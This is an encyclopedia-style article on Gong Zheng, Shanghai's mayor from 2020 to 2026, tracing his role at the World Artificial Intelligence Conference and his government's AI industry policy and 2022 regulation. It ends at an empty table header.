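# Gong Zheng, Mayor of Shanghai from 2020 to 2026, on AI development and governance

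## Gong Zheng's career, his office and the conference

Gong Zheng (龚正, born in March 1960) is a Chinese politician who headed Shanghai's city government from March 2020 to September 2026. His statements on AI are read abroad because Shanghai hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI event, which was held seven times while he was in office. He has no background in AI and was a customs official for most of his career.

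Gong took a degree in customs management in Beijing and joined the General Administration of Customs in 1982. Xing (2020), in *Gong Zheng elected mayor of municipality*, reports that he worked there for more than 25 years, the last of them as a deputy head, a post he reached in 2003. He entered provincial politics in 2008 as vice-governor of Zhejiang and later became Party secretary of its capital, Hangzhou. (A Party secretary heads the Communist Party in a city or province and ranks above its mayor or governor.) He moved to Shandong as deputy provincial Party chief in 2015 and became governor there in 2017.

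Shanghai's previous mayor, Ying Yong, left in February 2020 to run the Party in Hubei. Gong became acting mayor in March, and the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, elected him mayor on 21 July. In his speech to the congress, he took up three tasks that Xi Jinping had set the city in 2018: closer integration of the Yangtze River Delta, a new area of the free-trade zone at Lingang, and a stock-market board for technology companies. He also promised to protect jobs, trade and supply chains during the pandemic. AI does not appear in Xing's account of the speech. Gong inherited the conference, which was then two years old.

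Gong left office in stages. On 29 August 2026, Zhu Zhongming chaired a meeting of the city government's Party group as its new head, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Taps Former Finance Official Zhu Zhongming as Next Mayor* (2026). On 4 September, the standing committee of the city congress accepted Gong's resignation and made Zhu vice-mayor and acting mayor, according to *市十六届人大常委会第三十三次会议决定，朱忠明任上海市副市长、代理市长* (2026) from Shanghai Fabu, the city's official news service. On 6 November, the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, made Gong a vice-chair of its Financial and Economic Affairs Committee, according to the official list published by Xinhua, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会任命名单* (2026).

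None of these notices gave a reason for the change. Caixin described a younger generation taking over the city, and Gong was 66, an age at which provincial leaders commonly move to committee seats of this kind. By coincidence, the session that appointed him also ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026).

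### What a Shanghai mayor controls

The city's official profile, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Mayor of Shanghai*, described Gong as responsible for the overall running of the municipal government and listed his particular duties, among them development and reform (including energy and pricing), public finance, auditing, taxation, the free-trade zone and the Yangtze River Delta. The list did not include AI, industry or science. In 2026 a vice-mayor, Chen Jie, briefed the press on the conference and on the city's AI companies. A figure for Shanghai's AI industry may have come from Chen Jie or from one of the city's commissions, so it needs checking before anyone credits it to the mayor.

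Gong could shape policy through the city's plan and budget. Every year the mayor delivers the government work report, a speech to the city congress that reviews the past year and sets targets for the next. In February 2026 the congress approved Gong's report, the city's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 and the city-level budget for the year (Xinmin, 2026). The city government had prepared all three. A mayor who wants more computing power or more AI companies can set a target in the report and fund it in the budget, and the city's departments then have to work towards it.

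The Party secretary ranks above the mayor and sets the political line. In his first speech as acting mayor, Zhu promised to work "under the strong leadership of the municipal Party committee", and Huang Lixin, the head of the congress's standing committee, used the same phrase when she congratulated him. The order of his appointments also fits this relationship, since he led the government's Party group six days before the standing committee made him acting mayor. AI plans from Gong's government were therefore also acceptable to the Party leadership, and outsiders can seldom tell which parts Gong himself had pushed for.

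Gong served under two Shanghai Party secretaries: Li Qiang, until October 2022, and then Chen Jining, who was still in the post when Gong left. Li Qiang appears in the conference's history in two different offices, so his remarks there need a date to make clear which office he held. At the first conference, in 2018, he read out a letter from Xi as Shanghai's Party secretary, as China Daily reported at the time. In 2024 he spoke at the opening as China's premier, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). Chen Jining is also easy to confuse with Chen Jie, the vice-mayor.

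Beijing handles foreign policy, including at events in Shanghai, and the 2026 conference shows this division of labour fairly well. At the city's press conference on the preparations on 7 July, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, answered on international governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) records his remarks. Six days later the ministry announced that Xi would attend. On the closing day its spokesman, Lin Jian, presented the diplomatic results at his regular briefing, which Xinhua's *外交部介绍2026世界人工智能大会成果和亮点* (2026) reported in full.

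Speaking for the city at the close of the conference, Chen Jie called it "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", as quoted in China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Shanghai hosted the event but did not conduct the diplomacy. Gong could receive delegations, provide buildings and offer money, but he could not commit China to a position on AI governance. His statements on the subject are best read as repeating a national line unless they contain something specific to Shanghai.

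### The World Artificial Intelligence Conference

The first WAIC opened on 17 September 2018 and ran for three days. Xi sent a letter, and Vice-Premier Liu He spoke. The central government was a partner from the beginning, with six national bodies hosting the conference alongside the city, according to *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (SHEITC).

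In its early years the conference was mostly a meeting place for the industry. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) gives a year-by-year history in the organisers' cheerful tone. The 2019 event is remembered for a conversation between Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Elon Musk. In 2020, Gong's first year, the pandemic pushed much of the conference online, and the organisers counted more than 250 million views. The 2021 edition was the first to combine forums, exhibitions, competitions and demonstrations. The theme in 2022 was five years of achievements, and Gong gave the main opening address. In 2023 the main subjects were generative AI and robots.

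The largest change of format came in 2024. The organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, put it into the conference's name, and used the opening to release the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The list of hosts changed as well. The Foreign Ministry had not been among the hosts of 2018; in the list that UNIDO (2024), the United Nations' industrial development agency, gave for 2024, it comes first, ahead of the ministries for planning, education, science and industry. It came first again in 2026, when nine national bodies hosted the event with the city, as set out in Shanghai Fabu's *智能伙伴 共创未来！2026世界人工智能大会将于7月17日至20日举行* (2026). The other eight were:

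- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency
- the ministries of industry, education and science
- the commission that supervises state-owned companies
- the internet regulator
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Association for Science and Technology

Shanghai's government stands last in that list. Gong was thus the head of one host out of ten, although the city supplied the venue.

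Attendance at the conference has grown a great deal. More than 500 companies had registered for 2024, according to China Daily's *AI conference on global governance opens in Shanghai* (2024). There were more than 800 companies in 2025, on 70,000 square metres, and 1,117 in 2026, on over 100,000 square metres. The conference drew 72,000 guests in 2018 and, according to the organisers, more than 400,000 on-site visitors in 2026.

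These are the organisers' own numbers, and they do not always agree. On the day the 2026 conference closed, Lin Jian spoke of more than 3,000 exhibits, while China Daily's closing report gave 4,486. "Guests" and "visitors" may not mean the same thing. The city's preferred figure, 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of intended purchases in 2026, up a quarter on the year before, is the amount buyers said they meant to spend.

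By 2026 the name WAIC covered several events. The programme had six parts, spread over three districts of the city: forums, exhibitions, awards and competitions, demonstrations, support for start-ups, and recruitment. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference as a whole, but only about 80 countries and organisations were represented at the governance meeting, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). People attending different parts could spend four days at the conference and hardly meet. The speeches take place at the opening ceremony, and the official report of that ceremony is often the best evidence of what a mayor did there.

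### How to read an official report of a ceremony

Chinese state media use set wording to report ceremonies, and small words in it carry information. A good example is Xinhua's report on the 2026 opening, *习近平出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话* (Wang and Yang, 2026). The title means that Xi attended the opening and delivered a keynote speech.

Xi's speech comes first and takes up most of the report. The reporters call it a keynote speech (主旨讲话), summarise it point by point, and note that the full text will follow separately. Four guests follow in order of protocol, with the head of state before the heads of government: the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the secretary-general of the United Nations. Each gave an address (致辞). The reporters combine the four addresses into one paragraph of shared praise and concerns, so readers can't tell which guest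 said what.

Near the end, the report lists Chinese leaders who attended (出席), in order of Party rank, as Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang, Wang Yi "and others". Cai and Ding sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, and Wang, the foreign minister, sits one level below them on the Politburo. The report's last sentence is "Chen Jining presided over the opening ceremony."

To preside (主持) is to chair the ceremony and introduce its speakers. It is an honour and reflects a person's rank at the event, but it leaves nothing to quote. Chen Jining must have spoken from the stage that morning, but Wang and Yang quote none of what he said. Likewise, a report that Gong presided shows that he was there and had a suitable rank, but not what he thinks about AI. English versions sometimes blur the verbs, so the Chinese text is the one to check.

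Official reports of meetings also use a weaker term for attendance, 列席, which means sitting in without a vote. Shanghai Fabu described the vice-chairs of the congress's standing committee as "attending" the session that accepted Gong's resignation, and a vice-mayor and the president of the city's high court as "sitting in". The vice-mayor belonged to the government, and the legislature was making the decision.

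Wang and Yang do not mention Gong, though he was mayor of the city they were writing from. This does not show that he stayed away. Their list ends with "and others" (等), and Xinhua does not name officials as junior as a mayor when the president is on stage and the Party secretary is presiding. Reports also differ in whom they name. Gong unveiled a new robotics institute during the same conference, and China Daily's closing report names him, but the city government's own summary mentions the institute's opening without naming him.

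Documents need similar care, because the person who reads a text aloud may not be its author. Xinmin's notice of the February 2026 session describes Gong as delivering the work report "on behalf of the Shanghai Municipal People's Government" (代表上海市人民政府). The report's targets are the government's, and Gong answered for them as its head, but he did not necessarily come up with them.

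## What Gong said and did at the conference, 2020 to 2026

Gong chaired the opening at two of the seven conferences held while he was mayor and gave the main opening address at one. In the table, "no record found" means only that no report naming the person was found, so Gong may well have attended in 2024 and 2025.

| Opening day | Main speaker | Who presided | Gong's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
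| 9 July 2020 | Li Qiang, Party secretary | Gong, as acting mayor | Presided |
| 8 July 2021 | Li Qiang, Party secretary | Gong | Presided; one sentence quoted |
| 1 September 2022 | Gong | No record found | Gave the main address |
| 6 July 2023 | Chen Jining, Party secretary | No record found | Attended; toured the exhibition |
| 4 July 2024 | Li Qiang, premier | No record found | No record found |
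| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | No record found | No record found |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping, president | Chen Jining | Unveiled a robotics institute during the conference |

The main speaker outranked Gong every year except 2022, and by the end the difference in rank was very large. As the central government took more interest in the conference, Gong did less on its main stage.

### In the chair, 2020 and 2021

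Gong, still acting mayor, presided over the 2020 opening and Li Qiang gave the speech, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened* (2020). The commission did not quote Gong. Li wanted Shanghai to build open platforms for joint research, industry, city management and daily life. The heads of the United Nations agencies for industrial development and telecommunications spoke by video.

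The newspapers paid more attention to the guests. *建设AI“上海高地”* (Zhang and Tang, 2020), a full page in the next day's Wenhui Daily, collected their advice to the city and their investment plans, including a Tencent computing centre costing 40 billion yuan. Gong does not appear on the page. Zhu Min, an economist at Tsinghua University, told Shanghai to break up data monopolies and build a large data centre. A manager from the German software company SAP pointed out that manufacturing made up only 5% of China's AI market and said that Shanghai could set the example. (The manager is also called Li Qiang, written with the same characters as the Party secretary's name, so the remark is easy to misattribute.)

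In 2021 the arrangement was the same, except that Gong was now mayor. Xinmin Evening News (2021) put the roles in its headline: Xiao Yaqing, the minister of industry, gave an address, and Gong presided. Above them stood Li Qiang's speech, which contained the programme. Li set the city four aims:

- an open ecosystem, in which Shanghai would open up data, research platforms and places to try out AI, and work with cities, companies and institutes abroad
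- innovation clusters, with more original research and a stronger supply chain
- wide use of AI, in every trade and in people's homes
- safe and agile governance, meaning laws, standards and supervision that could become a "Shanghai solution" for other countries to draw on

Li also asked the audience to respond rationally to AI's risks and to balance development with security. Fourteen months later, the fourth article of the city's AI industry regulation repeated Li's four aims in almost the same words.

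Shanghai Daily's *The growing influence of AI stressed at WAIC opening* (2021) quotes one sentence from Gong, saying that Shanghai, as the largest economic centre, "will always stand in the forefront of pursuing AI development". The newspaper does not give the occasion.

The sentence is the kind a host makes, and it supports few conclusions. In it Gong named no target or policy and did not mention governance, although Li had made governance one of his four aims and the programme included a discussion of the global governance of AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. But Shanghai Daily gave most speakers only a line or two, so Gong may have discussed governance in remarks it did not report. Its quotation from Li is about the city's digital transformation and does not mention governance or safety either. The city commission's English notice of the same morning, *Global experts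 in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021), covers Li's speech but does not mention Gong.

### The opening address of 2022

On 1 September 2022 Gong gave the address himself. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022), a notice from a co-host, confirms he spoke at the opening ceremony. Shine's *AI ready to reshape all industries as WAIC speakers share visions* calls it the "opening keynote speech". None of the reports mentions Li Qiang, who was still Party secretary, or explains why the mayor spoke that year.

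The fullest account, *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (Wang, 2022), gives Gong only four short paragraphs. He began by saying that the combined output of Shanghai's larger AI companies (those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan) had passed 300 billion yuan in 2021, about $43.5 billion at the time. He said that a complete industrial chain had "basically formed" and that about a third of China's AI specialists worked in the city. Shanghai had also, he said, made many breakthroughs in key technologies, and it was building research platforms faster and bringing in more AI chips. He expected the city to see a batch of "benchmark" applications soon, meaning showcase projects for others to copy, because AI was spreading further into daily use.

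Gong's numbers match the city's other published figures. Xinmin Weekly, in a review of the decade that October, put the AI industry at 305.6 billion yuan and also said the city had a third of the country's AI workforce. Wenhui Daily (2023) reported that the output of the larger companies had risen from 134 billion yuan in 2018 to 382.1 billion in 2022. By these figures, the statement in Shine's version of the speech that output had doubled in recent years is correct but slightly understates the growth. All these figures probably come from the same city statistics, so their agreement shows little more than that Gong quoted them accurately.

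Gong's figure of 300 billion yuan is useful for following Shanghai's AI industry from one year to the next, but not for working out the city's share of China's AI industry. At the same ceremony Jin Zhuanglong, the new minister of industry, said by video that China's core AI industry was worth more than 400 billion yuan. Together, the two figures would give Shanghai roughly three-quarters of the national industry with a third of the specialists, which is hard to believe. The two men were almost certainly counting different things. Jin's "core" industry is likely to be the narrower measure, while Gong's figure covers the entire output of companies classed as AI companies.

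Both of Gong's main figures have since been updated. The city's industry commission estimated the AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, up over 30% in a year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). The commission may have defined the industry differently from Gong. Its director put the AI workforce at 180,000 at the 2022 conference, and China Daily's *Shanghai rising as leader in AI integration* (2026) put it at nearly 300,000. That was still about a third of the national total, because the workforce in the rest of the country had grown about as fast.

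Gong's claim about chips is the vaguest part of the address. In Wang's English, the "introduction of intelligent chips" was increasing, which could refer to new designs from Shanghai companies or to chips the city was buying. The difference mattered that week because of US restrictions on AI chip shipments. Midway through Wang's article, China Daily linked to a story about China's objections to the restrictions, but Wang reports nothing from Gong about them. Xinmin Weekly was more exact, reporting that Shanghai had a quarter of China's chip industry and 40% of the country's chip specialists, and that the city's factories were mass-producing chips at 14 nanometres. That was several generations behind the most advanced chips of the time.

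Gong agreed with the companies about applications. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, told the same audience that AI needed more commercial uses, since a start-up without business prospects would stall or lose money. The ceremony also included a list of typical cases from a scheme called "AI Empowers 100 Scenarios". The metaverse was fashionable that year, and there were plans for virtual versions of the Oriental Pearl television tower and the site of the Party's first congress. Gong's reported remarks don't mention it.

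Neither Wang nor Shine reports Gong saying anything about safety, ethics or international cooperation. He may still have mentioned them, since a news report is not a transcript and a mayor's opening address normally runs to much more than four paragraphs. Chinese officials often include a line on balancing development and security, and a reporter on a business story could easily drop it. But Wang did include such a line from Jin, who said that his ministry would coordinate development and safety and stick to opening up and cooperation. If Gong had said much about the subject, Wang would probably have reported that too. Gong most likely left it out or mentioned it only briefly.

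He must have known about it. Xinmin reported after the closing ceremony that the conference forums covered four fields, one of which was law and ethics, and that their topics included trustworthy AI.

Gong's reported remarks covered output, skilled staff, chips and customers, the subjects an investor in the audience would ask a mayor about. The previous four conferences had produced 155 major projects with a combined investment of 110.7 billion yuan, according to organisers' figures that Wang cites. At the close of the 2022 conference, companies signed up to another 25 projects, worth nearly 15 billion yuan.

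### Beside Chen Jining in 2023

In 2023 the main address went back to the Party secretary, by then Chen Jining. Chen promised to put the whole city's resources behind algorithms, chips, computing power and training data, and to adjust decisions quickly as the technology changed. He also committed to balancing development with governance and openness with security, by improving AI standards, safety rules and ethical norms.

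Gong and Chen both attended, which Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023) takes as a sign of the city's determination to develop AI. Before the ceremony they toured the exhibition with officials from the national ministries, according to Wenhui Daily. They looked at AI chips, large models and humanoid robots, heard how companies were using AI in different industries, and stopped at the stands of the state-owned conglomerate CITIC, the payments company Ant Group and Tencent. One exhibition was titled "Towards artificial general intelligence", a sign of how far ChatGPT had shifted the conversation since the metaverse conference ten months earlier.

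No remark by Gong from that day is known. The tour is weak evidence of his interests, because the organisers normally choose the route on such visits.

### After the national leaders arrived, 2024 to 2026

Reports barely mention Gong once the premier, and then the president, began giving the main speech. No record has been found of him giving a speech, speaking at a forum or taking part in a closing ceremony in 2024 or 2025.

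The nearest thing to a statement by Gong from those years comes from the Bund conference, a yearly technology and finance event in Shanghai. He visited it on 11 September 2025, about six weeks after that year's WAIC. The exhibits included a "robot town" and AI for health care, energy, travel and payments. Xinmin reported his remarks at some length. He said that frontier technologies such as AI were setting off a chain of changes and had entered a "golden window" for practical use. He said Shanghai should use its enormous stock of data and its many possible settings for AI, above all in finance, manufacturing and medicine. It should also, he said, bring in leading scientists and "unicorns" (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars), and build a world-leading financial-technology centre.

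These subjects are much the same as in 2022. Gong again spoke of benchmark applications. Three years after announcing that a batch was on its way, he was asking the city to create more. His list now included manufacturing, which the SAP manager had pointed out as a weak spot in 2020.

The city continued to use WAIC to attract investment, regardless of who gave the keynote. Companies signed 32 major projects worth more than 45 billion yuan at the 2025 conference, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality. In 2026 they again signed 32, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, and the state telecoms company China Unicom announced over 25 billion yuan for computing infrastructure in the city. Each year's project total was around three times that of 2022, when Gong made the sales pitch himself. Like the conference's purchase figures, these totals are for planned spending,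 not money already spent.

In July 2026, in his last recorded act at the conference, Gong unveiled the Shanghai Institute for Physical AI and Robotics. "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, usually through a robot. China Daily covers the unveiling in half a sentence, after the launch of an international competition in the same field, and does not mention the day, the institute's budget or anything Gong said. The subject fitted the exhibition, where more than 300 robots were on show. Gong's unveiling gave the institute the city's public backing, but it does not show that the institute was his idea.

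The vice-mayor, Chen Jie, spoke for the city that year. At the main forum, after the opening ceremony on 17 July, Chen Jie said that Shanghai aimed to become "an internationally influential highland for AI" through wider use and breakthroughs in models and chips, as quoted in China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Gong could have said the same in 2022, but the rest of Chen Jie's message was new. Shanghai was about to become the seat of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chen Jie promised that the city would use this to promote open-source AI and share the technology's benefits more widely, so that poorer countries would not fall further behind.

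Chen Jie returned to the theme when the conference closed on 20 July, listing five trends in the industry. Two were about governance: a move from written frameworks to action, and more weight on systems that are secure, open and governed multilaterally. The other three were technological breakthroughs, deeper use of AI in manufacturing and daily life, and the rise of young researchers and founders.

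Protocol is enough to explain why the mayor did not speak, without assuming a snub. The industry ministry sent a vice-minister, Ke Jixin, to the main forum, and a vice-mayor of Shanghai holds the same rank. In 2022, when Gong gave his address, the ministry's speaker was the minister.

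## The AI policy of Gong's government

Shanghai had an AI policy before Gong arrived. The city issued its first AI guideline in November 2017 and another 22 measures around the first conference in 2018, according to China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026). The title of a plan for 2019 to 2021 included "Shanghai highland" (上海高地), the official phrase for the city's aim of becoming an internationally influential AI centre. Gong's government added a law in 2022, then plans for large models, computing, robots and factories.

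### From a speech to a law

On 22 September 2022 the standing committee of the city congress passed a regulation on promoting the AI industry. Its Article 4 repeats the four aims of Li Qiang's speech at the 2021 conference. Kankanews (2021), a Shanghai news site, reported the speech at length. Beside the Chinese text of the regulation, the phrases differ only in word order and in Li's repeated "more" (更加):

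| Aim | Li Qiang, July 2021 | Article 4, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A connected, open ecosystem | 更加融通的开放生态 | 开放生态融通 |
| Active innovation clusters | 更加活跃的创新集群 | 创新集群活跃 |
| Super scenarios everywhere | 更加泛在的超级场景 | 超级场景泛在 |
| Safe and agile governance | 更加安全的敏捷治理 | 敏捷治理安全 |

The official English version, *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2022), makes the borrowing hard to see because it translates "agile governance" as "flexible governance" and the "Shanghai highland" as "an AI leader with international standing".

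Gong's departments did much of the work between the speech and the vote. On 27 December 2021 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, which is in charge of industry, issued a five-year plan for AI. The plan used Li's four aims as its "basic principles" and copied whole clauses of his explanations. It also set targets for 2025. The larger AI companies were to reach an output of 400 billion yuan, growing by at least 12% a year, and the city was to have 300,000 AI workers, 100 cases of AI in serious use and 500 demonstration companies.

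The commission acknowledged that Shanghai had few original results that could compete internationally, that most users were trying AI out in single settings away from their core business, and that laws, standards and supervision were incomplete. It promised to push for a local AI law and to explore regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under looser rules while officials watch. It also listed "exploring" such a law among the city's work between 2016 and 2020, so the idea was older than Li's speech, although the wording came from the speech.

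In February 2022 the city government put the regulation on its legislative plan for the year (China Banking News, 2022). Lu Weidong, the director of the city's justice bureau, said it would support Shanghai's ambitions in science and technology, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils new legislation plan* (2022).

In a notice of 19 July, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) asked organisations for "super scenarios", meaning large real-life settings in which to use AI. It said it was acting on a demand from the "main leader" of the municipal Party committee, whom it did not name. The description fits the Party secretary, and "super scenarios" was Li's phrase. The notice does not mention the mayor.

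The congress had published a draft by 2 September, the day after Gong's address at the conference, and took comments until the 13th, according to MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022). The draft already included the sandbox, the ethics committee and the trials in Pudong, so none of these came from the consultation. The congress voted nine days after the consultation closed. It is unclear whether the government or a committee of the congress formally tabled the bill. Gong headed the government that planned and scheduled the law, but none of these documents records a change that he asked for.

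*Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang, 2022) described the regulation as China's first at provincial level. Shenzhen's congress had already passed a city-level AI regulation on 30 August, but Shanghai's took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's.

### What the regulation requires

Most of the regulations' 72 articles are about promoting the industry. In the introduction to its translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology summarised their aims as gathering computing power, data centres, finance and talent for the city's AI companies, and using AI to run the city.

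Article 4 sets out the principles: people first, technology for good, innovation, and a leading role for the market. Article 5 requires the city government to draw up a plan for the AI industry, fit it into the general economic plan and help solve major problems. Article 6 puts the economy commission in charge and assigns some areas to other departments, such as infrastructure to the development and reform commission and online content to the internet regulator. Article 7 requires an expert advisory committee, which the city already had. These articles largely wrote down existing practice.

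The economy commission must set rules for supplying public computing power and make sure small and medium-sized companies can get it on affordable terms (Article 13). Officials must also promote the use of chips based on China's own technology in major computing projects (Article 40). Article 18 calls for a regularly updated list of public data open to AI companies, in fields including health and self-driving. It also calls for fair access for small companies and individual developers.

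The regulation also requires government bodies and state-owned companies to be the first to adopt the AI uses on an official list (Article 46). With approval, they can buy innovative products without an open tender (Article 47). Under Article 48, the economy commission collects and publishes information on where AI could be useful and builds real-life test sites. Article 50 gives the Pudong district more freedom to run trials of self-driving vehicles in commercial service, AI medical devices, drones and unmanned ships. By July 2023, the city had given 28 companies a total of 623 road-test licences and opened 1,800 kilometres of road to them, Wenhui Daily reported.

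Legislators passed the law two months before ChatGPT came out and the chatbot boom began. Article 71 takes its list of AI technologies from an earlier national plan. The list runs from machine learning to virtual reality but does not mention large models.

### Ethics, high-risk products and minor faults

The chapter on governance and security has only seven articles, and the most important is Article 65. It requires the city government to write, change or scrap rules as the technology develops, which is what officials mean by agile governance. High-risk products go on a list and need a compliance review based on necessity, legitimacy and controllability. For medium- and low-risk products, companies disclose information beforehand and officials can step in later. The article does not define high risk, and it leaves the detailed procedures to Gong's government without a deadline.

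Article 65 also allows departments to list minor offences that they will not punish, relying on criticism, guidance and talks instead. Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang quotes, defended this by arguing that scientific research means constantly making mistakes. That is a good argument for tolerating failed experiments, but the article covers breaches of the law anywhere in the development of the industry, including those unrelated to research. How lenient it is in practice depends on which offences the departments list.

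Article 66 creates an expert committee on AI ethics, which writes guidelines, assesses risks in areas such as health and public safety, and advises the departments. It has no power to stop a product. Article 67 prohibits:

- products that endanger state or public security
- products that endanger users' safety or property, or violate their privacy
- discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age, occupation or religion
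- the use of algorithms for unfair pricing, fraud or monopoly
- uses of deepfake technology that the state has banned

Employers may not set discriminatory conditions when they use AI for hiring, promotion or work assignments (Article 69). Public services that use AI must offer alternatives for older people, disabled people and other groups who need them (Article 70).

The regulation contains no penalties of its own, so enforcing these bans depends on other laws. Article 16 encourages but does not require companies whose algorithms affect the public interest to submit an evaluation and describe the algorithm in terms the public can understand.

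Newspapers stressed different parts of the law. On the day of the vote, Xinmin Evening News ran a headline saying that AI development must keep to "behavioural bottom lines" (行为底线), and printed the list of banned acts. Wang, writing in English for China Daily, led with the relaxed rules. Wang's emphasis is closer to that of the text itself. The harms named in the regulation are to users, workers, consumers and the state. Its closest reference to keeping advanced AI under human control is the unexplained word "controllability" in Article 65.

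### From large models to factories, 2023 to 2025

The city's measures on large models followed in 2023. Fudan University had already released MOSS, a conversational model, in February, and the AI company SenseTime and several others in the city had released models within months, according to Wenhui Daily.

The city brought many of the new companies together in Xuhui district, at the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center (模速空间). *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024) reports that more than 80 developers had moved in by July 2024. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted more than 150 companies there at the end of 2025.

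The 2024 plan, 模塑申城, a pun meaning roughly "moulding Shanghai with models", was meant to spread AI across the city. The science commission describes it as a chain of computing power, training data, models and applications. Work on data began early, and in its review of 2024 the commission mentions the plan alongside a programme to make training data widely available and a million-item dataset for embodied AI (AI in robots).

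In April 2025 Xi Jinping visited Shanghai and urged it to lead in every aspect of AI development and governance, as Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) recounts. The city issued at least five AI documents that year:

- measures to expand the use of AI
- guidelines on cloud computing for AI, covering 2025 to 2027
- a plan to strengthen open source
- a plan for the embodied AI industry
- a plan for "AI + manufacturing"

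The science commission's review lists these without sums or targets, but reports developments in the same fields. The city began linking its computing centres under a common identification system, and 16 suppliers were selling computing power through a "supermarket" at the Xuhui centre. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, made two of its models open source. Robot makers released new humanoids and open datasets and formed an alliance for trial production. Shanghai was already strong in robotics. *Shanghai accelerates high-quality development of its artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), describes Qinglong, a 1.85-metre humanoid from a robotics centre that national and local authorities had set up together. The commission does not say which of the year's developments resulted from the new documents.

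It lists all five under a heading about improving the "governance system" (治理体系), although their titles are about expanding the industry. "Governance" in a Shanghai document can evidently mean the general arrangements for a sector, so a mention of AI governance is not by itself evidence of concern about safety.

The figure most often given for the city's AI spending is 100 billion yuan, but newspapers have used it to mean different things. China Daily used it in 2026 for a fund supporting Shanghai's AI industry. In 2023, Wenhui Daily used it for the capital that a city AI fund would attract, which would mean that much of the money would come from other investors.

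### The 2026 work report and the five-year plan

Gong delivered his last government work report on 3 February 2026, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai in numbers* (2026) records. He said the city would step up its "AI+" initiative with more computing infrastructure, industry data and "vertical" models, each built for one industry. He also promised wider use of smart devices and at least 50 advanced smart factories within the year, according to China Daily's *Shanghai accelerates 'AI+' integration, innovation in key industries in 2026* (2026).

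The factories are the only AI promise with a number in the fuller version of that article, which was republished by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The article mentions neither AI safety nor AI governance, though it covers only part of a long speech. The target fits a policy of getting AI into ordinary industry. However, the article doesn't define an "advanced" smart factory, and without that standard people outside the government can't tell whether 50 is ambitious.

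Most of the passage drew on existing policy. "AI+" is a national initiative that the city was carrying out in 2025, according to the science commission, and computing, data and models are the first three links of the 2024 plan. Gong said that high-value patents per 10,000 residents had risen from 29.6 to 65 over the previous five years. According to the article, research spending had reached about 4.5% of the city's GDP. Both figures cover all fields of technology.

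Gong repeated the programme in a signed article for Xinhua Daily Telegraph, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai mayor outlines 2026 priorities* (2026) summarises. The summary lists AI as one of three leading industries, with chips and biomedicine, and again under "AI+". Its item on public safety covers construction, fire protection and policing rather than AI.

On 18 May Gong presented the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 to Chinese and foreign reporters. The city's English summary, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2026), does not mention AI, though the plan itself may well include more on it, since the departments were to present their own parts later. Gong went through five priorities: Shanghai's role as an international centre, new industries, domestic demand and trade, reform, and the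 quality of city life. The recorded questions were about basic research, opening up to foreign business, and the ageing population. On research, he promised scientists long-term support for high-risk work, which could help with the shortage of original results that the economy commission had admitted in 2021.

### Testing the results

A registered model is a generative AI model that has completed the filing China requires before a company offers it to the public. Shanghai had 34 in July 2024, according to Jin and Qian. The science commission counted 60 at the end of that year and 137 at the end of 2025. The increase suggests a lot of activity, but these are running totals of filings and don't measure how good the models are or whether anyone uses them.

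The figures of 348 larger AI companies and about 380 billion yuan in output are for 2022. Wenhui Daily printed them with that date on 6 July 2023, citing the economy commission. Jin and Qian, writing in July 2024, gave the same figures for "last year", which would be 2023, but full-year figures for 2023 could not have existed when Wenhui Daily printed them. Jin and Qian probably used old figures without noticing their age.

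Other city figures also kept appearing for years. Wenhui Daily's article gives 58 model settings for AI use, in three batches. The economy commission had already reported the same figures for the end of 2020, and the city announced another batch at the 2021 conference.

With the dates corrected, the output of the larger AI companies looks like this:

| Year | Output, billion yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
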